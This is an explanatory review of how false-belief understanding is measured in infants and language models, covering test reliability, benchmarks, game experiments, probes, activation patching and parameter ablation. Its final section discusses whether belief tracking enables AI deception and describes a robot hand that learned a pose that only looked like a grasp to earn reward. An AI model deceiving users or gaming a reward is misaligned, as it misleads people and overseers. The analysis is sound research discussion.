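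Suppose that half of a group of infants understand false beliefs and that two tasks measure exactly this. Infants who understand look at the correct place 80% of the time, and the others do so 50% of the time. With one trial per task, 65% of looks are correct, and the proportion of infants who are correct on both tasks is (0.8² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.445. The correlation is then

(0.445 − 0.65²) / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.10,

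although the true correlation is 1. Researchers would need about 800 infants for an 80% chance of detecting it. If each task had 12 trials, the correlation would rise to 0.57, and about 22 infants would be enough.

Tests can also agree for the wrong reason, such as a shared demand on memory. Dörrenberg and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Thoermer and colleagues, in which infants' anticipatory looking in a story about a moved object predicted their later answers to direct questions in other stories about moved objects, but not in other kinds of false-belief task. The children may have understood belief early, or they may just have been good at keeping track of moved objects.

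### Four measures and 66 two-year-olds

Dörrenberg and colleagues gave 66 two-year-olds in Hamburg three tasks that yielded four measures. All the children began with the original videos from the 2007 two-window study. As in other repetitions, their first looks mostly fitted the character's belief only when that belief matched the ball's last position. Among children who had anticipated correctly in familiarisation, 79% looked at the correct window when the belief matched that position and 30% did when it didn't.

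The next task came from a 2010 study by Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra. An experimenter puts two unfamiliar toys in two boxes, and someone else swaps them, either while he watches or while he is away. He then points to one box and asks for the "Sefo" inside it. He wants the toy in that box if he saw the swap, but the toy now in the other box if he missed it. On the first trial, 71% of children chose the box he pointed to when he had seen the swap, compared with 63% when he had not. The difference was not significant, so the children seem mostly to have followed his pointing.

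The last task was a new video in which an actor returned and reached into one of two boxes. It measured looking time and pupil widening, which usually accompanies heightened attention. Each child saw one reach that fitted the actor's belief and one that did not. The children looked longer at the reach that did not fit, but only if they saw it first.

This order effect doesn't rule out a steady preference for the misfitting reach. Children who saw the misfitting reach first looked at it about 4.2 seconds longer than at the other, while those who saw it second looked at it about 0.4 seconds less. Both figures would fit a steady preference of 1.9 seconds if interest fell by 2.3 seconds from one reach to the next. However, on the first reach alone, which is the closest match to the original looking-time studies, looking times for the two reaches did not differ significantly among children whose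 actor had a false belief.

The pupil results were more promising. On the first reach, pupils widened by 11% when the actor with a false belief acted against it and by 4% when he acted on it. The measure was new, so this did not replicate an earlier finding. Such a measure can also easily mislead. Pupils were wider just after the actor with the false belief returned than at the same point in the true-belief video, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the moments just after each actor reappeared.

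The correlations between measures were mostly close to zero:

| Measures | Correlation | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory looking and looking time | −0.25 | 21 |
| Anticipatory looking and pupil widening | 0.11 | 21 |
| Anticipatory looking and fetching the toy | 0.18 | 24 |
| Looking time and fetching the toy | 0.00 | 46 |
| Pupil widening and fetching the toy | −0.04 | 23 |
| Looking time and pupil size | 0.71 | 22 |

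The anticipatory-looking scores come from the version that children tended to pass. The rows with 46 and 22 children combine those who saw true-belief and false-belief scenarios. The last row shows the only strong agreement that held for false beliefs, but both of its measures came from the same seconds of the same video. The comparison also used the pupil's absolute size instead of how much it widened, so a child who was generally more alert might score high on both measures.

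These samples are too small to rule out a real relation. With 24 children, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The anticipatory-looking task was also unreliable. Children who looked at the correct window in one familiarisation trial were *less* likely to do so in the other (a correlation of −0.36), apparently because they looked where the hand had last appeared. Such an unreliable task would be expected to correlate weakly with other tasks even if they all measured the same ability. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt these tasks as tests of individual children, but only weak evidence that they measure different abilities.

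### The defenders' answer

Defenders of early competence have long distinguished understanding a belief from meeting a task's other demands, and they can use this distinction to explain the missing correlations. Looking longer at an odd reach only requires a reaction. Looking ahead requires a prediction within seconds, and fetching the right toy requires working out what an adult wants, choosing a box and acting. A child who understands beliefs could therefore pass one task and fail another. Dörrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that reactions may be easier to obtain than predictions, and they point out that nothing in the toy task explains why the experimenter does not fetch the toy himself.

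However, researchers designed all these tasks to demand little, and most infants in the original studies passed them. The children also did better on the toy task when the experimenter had watched the swap, even though that version makes nearly the same demands. The comparison is imperfect because a child can pass the true-belief version just by following the pointing.

The answer also creates a problem for defenders of early false-belief understanding. In 2018, they argued that 11 different methods had all produced evidence of it. That agreement is strong evidence only if the methods measure the same ability, and the more their demands differ, the harder this is to check.

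### Stating a belief and applying it

A language model can answer hundreds of items in each format, so noise is easier to reduce. But it is difficult to find individuals whose scores can be correlated. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* that copies of one model given the same prompt behaved so alike that the differences between them meant little. Most researchers instead compare a model's average scores on different kinds of task.

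Early results varied by task. Jones and colleagues gave the 2022 version of GPT-3 a set of six tasks called EPITOME. The model did about as well as people at explaining why characters say things they do not literally mean (83% against 86%). In another task, a speaker says something like "it's cold in here" when the heater is broken. The remark is probably a complaint if the speaker knows the heater is broken, but it may be a request to turn the heater on if the speaker doesn't. GPT-3 treated every such remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew. However, the same model's word probabilities in false-belief stories did depend on what the character knew.

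Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this gap directly with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- *Mental state.* Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- *Behaviour.* Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- *Judgement.* Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

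Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A later version of the study covers 21 models, including these:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

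Scores far below 50% mean that a model was not guessing. Most of these models usually called it unreasonable to buy the mouldy crisps, as if Mary knew about the mould. Three-year-olds make a similar error when they point to the marble's real location. But "reasonable" is ambiguous, and a model might take it to mean that buying the crisps was a good idea.

The stories have no true-belief controls. The character is always unaware, so a model that always denied awareness would score 100% on the mental-state question. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, scored 92% on that question but only 22% on behaviour. The larger 3B version scored 62% on the mental-state question. A habit of answering "no" seems a likelier explanation for the smaller model's 92% than an ability to infer what the character knows. The high scores in the first column may therefore overstate how well some models infer what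 people know. If so, part of the gap between the mental-state and behaviour scores comes from the test.

Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap by showing three models their own answers to the mental-state question. Scores on the behaviour question rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o, from 58.2% to 89.5% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the judgement question, Claude reached 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% and Llama 25.8%. Telling the models to think step by step helped much less on behaviour and left all three below 40% on judgement. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the models must predict what her neighbour will do. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour did not know about the snake.

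### Who raises the question of belief

The effect of the reminder fits an argument by Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) in *Mind Your Theory*. They divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is recognizing that someone's beliefs matter and how many layers of belief to consider, and the second is working out what those beliefs are. A question such as "Where does Sally think the marble is?" does the first step for the model, so it only has to do the second. Gurney and colleagues had raised a similar objection to direct questions.

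In a small check supporting this, Wagner and colleagues took 100 questions from each of two difficult belief tests and asked models how many layers of belief each question involved. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on one test and 86% on the other. Its scores were the same whether or not it saw the story, so the wording of the questions was enough to identify the number of layers. Earlier studies had found that related models correctly answered only 59% and 50% of the questions on these tests, which suggests that models find reasoning about the beliefs harder than recognizing how many layers are involved.

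The check supports the claim about the tests better than any claim about models. The instructions explained what a layer of belief was and gave examples, so a model could do well by counting words like "thinks". The result does not show that a model would overlook beliefs if nobody mentioned them. The behaviour question in *SimpleToM*, which is only about what Mary will do, comes closer to testing this. A full test would also include stories in which nobody's beliefs matter, since a system can also make the opposite mistake of inferring hidden motives where there are none.

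### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Games allow a stricter comparison, because a player who can predict an opponent's next move should be able to exploit it. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. It measures adaptation by regret, the reward an ideal player would have earned minus the reward the model earned. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the difference between the two abilities the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

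In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best reply never changes, so an ideal player earns 1 point per round. When asked, Meta's Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had chosen the best reply to its own predictions, it would have earned 0.95 points per round. It earned 0.03, about what random play would earn. Mixtral, another open model, also predicted well but earned only 0.46, while a simple program that learned from past rounds earned 0.92.

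These results show a clear separation between prediction and choice, but they involve very little theory of mind. A model can predict "rock" after 20 rocks by continuing the pattern, without representing an opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they use "theory of mind" for useful behaviour and do not require a model of anyone's mental states. The models' random play may also reflect the standard game-theory advice to mix the three moves evenly against an unknown opponent. Both models are now several generations old.

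Sohail and colleagues used newer models and opponents that adapt. In their inspection game, the model plays an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while a computer employer decides whether to inspect. The employer learns from the employee's past choices, so a predictable employee does badly. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's chat model chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds, and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%. The researchers then told the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

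| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but accurate prediction cannot explain why the other two models improved. A simpler explanation is that the extra instruction stopped them from repeating one choice, which made them harder to exploit. Across the groups of models and people, those that switched choices more often also earned more.

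GPT-5, a reasoning model, did about as well as people in this game without the extra instruction. It did better than people at rock-paper-scissors, where its results improved as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and people had to remember them. Predicting first did not change DeepSeek's overall score in rock-paper-scissors.

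### Bringing a belief about

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) has the most closely matched tests of answering and acting. The researchers gave models a goal, such as making a person believe that an object is in one room when it is in another. The model had to achieve this by moving people and objects. For example, it could let the person see the object in the first room, send the person out, and then move the object. For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same beliefs came about and asked the model questions about it. A model passed the acting test only if it achieved every part of the goal, and the question test only if it answered every question correctly.

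The researchers had 440 such pairs of false-belief tasks. The percentages and correlations below are calculated from the number of pairs in which each model passed both tasks, only one, or neither.

| Model | Passed the questions | Passed by acting | Correlation across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 0.05 |
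| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 0.10 |

GPT-5 scored lowest of these four models on the questions but was by far the best on the action tasks. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 people who did the action tasks, although the people used a click-and-drag display and the models used text.

GPT-5 passed one version and failed the other in 136 of the 440 pairs, and the correlation between its results on the two formats is close to zero. Its nearly equal averages are therefore weak evidence that both formats measure one ability. Slater and colleagues find that failing the questions predicts failing to act for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, failed 69% of the action tasks whose questions it had failed, compared with 53% of all action tasks. The link is weak even for these models. Noise could again be part of the reason, since a model that ran the same task twice might pass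 once and fail once. To check this, researchers would have to repeat each task several times and measure how consistent the results are within each format.

In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues introduced MindGames, a task that also requires a model to change what someone thinks, but by presenting facts in a chat. According to Slater and colleagues, the task has no matching questions for each item, so it cannot show whether a model fails to act on beliefs it could have stated.

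All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the size of the gaps may have changed. But the gap between GPT-5's results in *SimpleToM* and in the action tasks shows that a single score isn't enough to describe even one model.

### Separate abilities or different demands

When a model answers questions about beliefs correctly but fails to act on those beliefs, it may have separate abilities for describing beliefs and using them. Or it may have one ability that shows up only when the task demands little else. To act, a model has to plan several steps in the right order and satisfy every part of the goal at once, which would be difficult even if the task didn't involve beliefs.

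Slater and colleagues found that having to act instead of answering multiplied Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by 0.65 when the goal involved only true beliefs, but by 0.13 when it involved false ones. Acting in itself was therefore not the main problem. But false-belief goals usually take more planning, because the model has to keep someone from seeing an event, and these extra steps could explain the larger drop.

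A better test would compare beliefs with something that can be out of date in the same way but involves no mind, such as a photograph. In the belief task, the model must make Liam think that a clock is in the cupboard when it is in the drawer. In the photograph task, the latest picture must show the clock in the cupboard when it is in the drawer. Both tasks take the same steps in the same order, and both can have matching questions. The scores in this table are invented:

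| Task | Questions | Actions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Photographs, if acting is the difficulty | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Photographs, if using beliefs is the difficulty | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

If the drop were specific to beliefs, researchers could help locate the cause by telling the model after each move what Liam now believes. If the model then succeeded, it could use beliefs in planning but had not kept track of them without a reminder. If it still failed, the problem would be in using them. A matching reminder about the photograph would show whether extra information of any kind helps.

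Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that theory of mind requires a causal model of how mental states and behaviour are connected, which ordinary benchmarks do not test for. If a system used one such model for every task, its statements about what a character believes should fit its predictions of what that character will do, even when both are wrong. Researchers could therefore look for matching errors as well as matching correct answers.

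The same design would work for young children, with one pair of tasks that share a story but require different responses and another pair that share a response but differ in whether beliefs matter. The obstacle is the number of trials, because 12 for each of four combinations would mean 48 per child, more than twice as many as in the longest anticipatory-looking task in the replications.

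## Looking for belief representations inside the model

Infant researchers can only infer what a baby represents from its behaviour and from coarse measures of brain activity. If a language model's parameters are public, researchers can record every number it computes while processing the Sally-Anne story, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers want to know whether the activations contain information about what a character believes, and whether the model uses that information when it answers.

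### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it calculates

*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers then check the probe on examples left out of its training.

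In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher, then trained one set of probes to predict whether Noor would think the statement was true and another to predict whether it actually was.

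| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True in Noor's view? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

A probe that picked up only the facts, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would be right about Noor's belief in half the rows.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head. Probes on many heads could identify the facts, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Far fewer could identify the character's view; most did no better than guessing, and the best, in a middle layer, reached 78.3%. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so the best would beat chance even if none carried any information. The researchers therefore averaged the results over 100 random divisions of their data, and the top ten heads stayed reliably above 75%. When they trained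 new probes on stories about moved objects written in a different style, mostly the same heads did well. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied similar probes to a model that also takes video, and probes on many heads could identify the main character's belief.

### Pushing the activations

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the model's answers. They shifted the output of selected heads in a fixed direction, usually one that a probe had found, while the model answered questions about what characters believed. They did the same with a second small model, DeepSeek-7B. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly.

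| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character thinks this is true" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| "This is false in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
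| "The character thinks this is true, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction that best predicted the character's view had almost no effect on Mistral's answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal about the facts outweighed it. The last direction worked best, but it may simply have made the models more likely to choose the false statement. That would explain why DeepSeek's false-belief answers improved, its true-belief answers got worse and its "both" score hardly changed. Mistral's "both" score nearly doubled, which is more impressive, but Mistral started with a strong preference for the facts, and cancelling a fixed preference can uncover sensitivity that was already there.

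Some of Mistral's improvement also had little to do with belief. The paper's appendix lists the false-belief answers that changed from wrong to right. In at least four of these, the model had originally stated the correct belief but put the wrong letter in front of it. For example, it wrote "a) Carlos believes the nest contains eggs" when that was option b.

The effect of the pushes carried over to other tasks. Directions found with belief questions raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting a mistaken character's action from 30% to 40%, while random directions raised it only to 31%. Mistral's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, stayed the same, so the pushes had not disrupted the model as a whole.

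### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can find information that the model never uses, or information that merely accompanies a belief. Zhu's stories follow a template in which the original state comes first and the change second. A probe could therefore be right about Noor's view if the activations combined the order of mention with the words "does not see". Several controls make such explanations less likely:

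- *Shuffled labels.* Researchers assign the labels at random and retrain the probe, which should then fall to chance on new stories. Its accuracy on the training stories is no guide. A head in Mistral-7B outputs 128 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any set of labels on up to 129 examples.
- *Grouped divisions.* Near-copies of a story all go into the training set or all into the test set, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising them.
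- *Balanced stories.* Cues such as the character's presence go equally often with each answer, as in the passages by Trott and colleagues.
- *New story types.* A probe trained on swapped milk should also work on a hidden belt.

A probe can be perfectly accurate and pass such checks, yet detect something the model does not use. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one seven-billion-parameter model, a probe on the colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether it came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. Its accuracy fell to about chance with shuffled labels. But the part of the activations that controlled which colour the model named worked the same way for questions about belief and questions about reality. The probe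 may have detected only that "believes" came shortly before one colour and "in reality" before the other.

Steele and colleagues also cite research on how fragile such readings are. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) reported that belief representations in language models are brittle. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) criticised methods that look for a model's own beliefs by coherence alone, for example by searching for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Many signals unrelated to truth would also flip when someone adds "not". The two philosophers have proposed that an internal state should count as a belief only if it is accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and the model uses it.

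### How a model looks back through a story

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) went beyond probes and traced how a model gets from a story to an answer. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob could not see Carla, the right answer for what he believes the cup holds is "unknown".

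Their method, activation patching, uses two versions of a story. The researchers run the model on both, copy the activations at one token and one layer from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, they found these steps:

1. *Numbering.* The model marks Bob and Carla as first and second character, and does the same for the containers and the drinks.
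2. *Filing.* At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for "second drink" (layers 33 to 38).
3. *Looking back.* A question about Carla's cup brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the last token. They match the ones stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink" (layers 34 to 52).
4. *Fetching the word.* The model uses that mark to retrieve "coffee" itself (layers 52 to 56).

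The best evidence for the third step is an answer that was wrong in both stories. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, in the first story and "tea", the first drink mentioned, in the other. The researchers copied activations at the last token from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model output "tea", so they had copied the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it output "beer", the first drink mentioned in the "coffee" story. They had apparently copied the instruction "first drink", which the model then applied to that story. A model that had only memorised stories and endings would not be expected to do this.

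Other stories added a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." When the researchers copied this sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 into a story where Bob could not see Carla, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the question's activations worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the researchers had to copy both, which suggests that the model was matching one against the other. They could not determine exactly what the model retrieved, but the results were consistent with a marker identifying the character Bob could see.

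The task was easier than a standard false-belief test in two ways. First, the prompt told the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, so the model did not have to supply that principle. Second, the characters either know what is in a container or don't, and none has a false belief. ManyBabies 2 tested the same distinction between knowledge and ignorance in toddlers. Prakash and colleagues repeated some experiments with stories like the one about Noor, which do include false beliefs, and found similar steps in similar layers, though they describe that evidence as preliminary.

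*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching on computer code, cites warnings that the method's results can vary substantially with the choice of stories and measure. A successful patch is evidence that certain activations contribute to an answer in one set-up, but it may leave much of the process unexplained.

### Damaging a few parameters

Patching changes a model's activity while it reads one story. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, instead changed the model's parameters permanently. They later published the work as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. They first estimated how much each parameter mattered for a set of false-belief stories and their controls:

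sensitivity of parameter *i* = average over stories of (∂ℓ / ∂θᵢ)²,

where ℓ measures the model's error and θᵢ is the parameter. A high value means that a small change in the parameter would affect the answers a lot. The researchers selected the most sensitive parameters, left out any that also mattered for ordinary text, and replaced the rest with an average value. In some models they changed as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 out of eight billion.

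They tested 15 small models on Kosinski's stories. These are five of the results, before and after the change:

| Model | False belief: labelled bag | False belief: moved object | Control: told what is in the bag | Control: told about the move | Average of all eight story types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% → 32% | 48% → 20% | 95% → 82% | 73% → 51% | 62% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88% → 96% | 68% → 64% | 90% → 67% | 47% → 23% | 61% → 52% |
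| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 25% | 43% → 13% | 93% → 65% | 70% → 55% | 67% → 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 19% → 55% | 11% → 13% | 77% → 40% | 48% → 40% | 38% → 38% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74% → 73% | 61% → 63% | 93% → 90% | 78% → 79% | 62% → 63% |

In the first and third models, false-belief scores fell sharply, but so did scores on the controls, where the character knows the truth. In the two instruction-trained models, control scores fell the most, and some false-belief scores rose. If the change had removed a specific ability to represent false beliefs, control scores should have stayed mostly the same.

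Wu and colleagues' other findings suggest broader damage. The altered models became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and most also did worse on MMLU. The sensitive parameters were closely connected with rotary position encoding, which most of these models use to track the positions of words in a text. Jamba, which does not use it, was hardly affected. A model that loses track of word positions will struggle with any story in which it matters who did what and when.

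The researchers compared their change with changes to randomly chosen parameters, which did no harm. But a random set of parameters is unlikely to matter for any task. A better comparison would use parameters selected in the same way for another task, such as following a story that involves objects but no people. The table also shows the most harmful setting they tried for each model, which exaggerates the typical effect. A press release from Stevens Institute of Technology nonetheless quotes one of the researchers saying that the models use these patterns to "form internal 'beliefs'".

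### Machinery shared with photographs and facts

A mechanism that also handles things other than beliefs is weaker evidence that a model has a concept of belief. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) compared beliefs with photographs, a comparison missing from the action tasks in the previous section. In Qwen2.5-14B, a group of attention heads responded when an earlier representation no longer matched the world. These heads affected the model's answers whether the outdated representation was a person's belief or a photograph. Sahin concludes that the model probably solves classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism that is neither specialised for minds nor based on memorised stories.

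Steele and colleagues reached a similar view with models of seven and 14 billion parameters from three families. They found one component that held the colour and another, at the end of the question, that selected whose colour to report. To test the second component, they copied it from a sentence about someone's belief involving a different object and colour. Every time, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, not the colour in the other sentence. Deleting this component from one model cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while deleting a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

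The colour component was shared between beliefs and facts, and also between stated and inferred beliefs. Some stories stated what Anna believed, while others required the model to infer it from what she had seen. In the second kind, changing who was visible to her changed the answer in about 99% of cases. Activations that controlled one kind of answer largely controlled the other. In a companion paper, the same team reports that these components are also used for fictional and hypothetical statements.

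*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) reports evidence that theory of mind in language models is also integrated with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. None of this rules out belief tracking, since people might also use one skill to reason about outdated beliefs and outdated photographs.

### Larger models and beliefs about beliefs

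Newer models can be tested on harder questions, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a question may be easier than it looks, because if all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where the cake is. In one earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four layers of belief needed a separate event for each layer.

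The researchers wrote new questions that always do. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 74% with one layer and 20% with four when they had to answer directly. With reasoning switched on, they averaged about 60% with four layers. People also found the questions hard, although they could not reread the stories.

To see where the errors came from, You and colleagues blocked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from accessing one paragraph at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event made its answer at least 160,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs that settled the intermediate beliefs had a much smaller effect. Many wrong answers would have been correct for a question with fewer layers of belief, and in those cases the model had usually relied on the paragraph that would settle the simpler question.

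Information about each person went from that person's name to the end of the question without passing through the other names. The models therefore do not seem to build Amy's view of Ben's view of Carol's view one step at a time. They did better when they only had to write down who had witnessed each event and a separate program looked up the answer. On the questions with the fewest shortcuts, Gemma's accuracy rose from about 10% to 58%.

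Companies do not release the parameters of the leading closed models, so the findings about internal mechanisms come from open models that outside researchers can examine. The closed models may work differently.

### Belief tracking or a record of who saw what

The mechanisms found so far do part of what belief tracking requires. Models can distinguish the colour Anna believes an object has from its real colour, and they use statements about who saw what to select which one to report. But the record that Prakash and colleagues found links a character, an object and the object's state, much like a registration in the minimal theory of mind. The model also seems to retrieve this record when asked a question, and need not keep track continuously of what each character thinks.

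A rule can always produce the same answers as a belief, but access to the model's activations helps researchers tell the two apart. A model that goes directly from "Sally was away" to "basket" has no intermediate record of her belief to change. If a model does have one, researchers should be able to edit it from "basket" to "box" and change the answers about where Sally thinks the marble is, where she will look and what she will tell a friend, without changing the answer about where the marble really is. The edit should work whether Sally saw the marble, heard about it or inferred its location from a clue.

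Existing studies cover only parts of this test. Steele and colleagues showed that stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from sight share a component, but they did not ask what the character would do next. Zhu and colleagues extended the work from beliefs to actions, but the effect was modest and may have come from a general shift towards false statements.

The altered stories offer another test, because they require a model to work out what a character can see. Researchers could check whether a transparent bag produces the same internal signal as a sentence saying that Sam can see inside it. If the signals differ, they could copy the one from the explicit story into the story about the bag. If the model then answered "popcorn", its mistake would be failing to infer what Sam sees, and it would otherwise be tracking her belief correctly. If it still answered "chocolate", the mistake would be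 in how it uses what Sam sees to update her belief.

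## From tracking beliefs to deceiving

A system that can work out what someone believes may also be able to give that person a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann connect the two abilities directly. They argue that an agent cannot set out to create false beliefs unless it understands that others can have them. They trace the idea to Wimmer and Perner, who noted in 1983 that a deceiver has to make the other person's wrong belief a step in a plan. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, warns that a language model sensitive to what its users know could deceive or manipulate them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

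1. To deceive someone is to cause a false belief in that person on purpose.
2. Causing a false belief on purpose requires representing what the other person believes.
3. Language models pass false-belief tests, so they represent what others believe.
4. Language models therefore have a component of deception.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it is little help in predicting what a model will do, because honest behavior also depends on tracking beliefs. A teacher, for example, has to notice which of a pupil's beliefs are false. Street also hopes that theory of mind will help models guess what a user means by a vague request and leave out what the user already knows.

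Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt the third step. Models that passed the standard stories often failed altered ones, and a model can pass many tests by following a rule about who saw what, without keeping a record of anyone's belief. Whether the first two steps hold depends on what counts as deception.

### Deception with and without intent

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, starts from a definition used for people and animals: X deceives Y if X intentionally causes a false belief in Y and benefits from it. Hagendorff assumes that language models have no intentions and so adopts a functional version, which requires only that a model's output look as if the model had such an intention. Hagendorff reserves the word "deception" for a systematic pattern that benefits the deceiver, so a single error, such as a chatbot inventing a book title, does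 not count even though it misleads the user.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a deceiver must also privately keep an accurate record of the facts while giving someone else false information. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The definitions disagree about many cases:

| Case | Misleads systematically, to someone's advantage? | Needs an accurate record of the facts? | Needs a record of the other's belief? |
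|---|---|---|---|
| A moth coloured like bark | Yes | No | No |
| A robot hand that hovers between a ball and the camera, so that it seems to hold the ball | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot that invents a book title | No | No | No |
| A chatbot whose developer trained it to deny a product's fault | Yes | No | No |
| A thief who plants a false clue after working out what the detective has seen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

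Hagendorff mentions a real case in which researchers tried to train a robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned a position that merely looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. It could learn this from reward alone, with no information about what anyone watching believed.

The argument works only if "deception" means the same thing throughout. If deception requires intent, the second step is nearly true by definition, but researchers who catch a model misleading someone must still show that it did so on purpose. If misleading signals are enough, deception is much easier to establish, but the second step is false, and false-belief tests reveal little about which systems will deceive. The argument looks stronger than it is when someone uses the strict definition to link deception to theory of mind and the loose one to collect examples.

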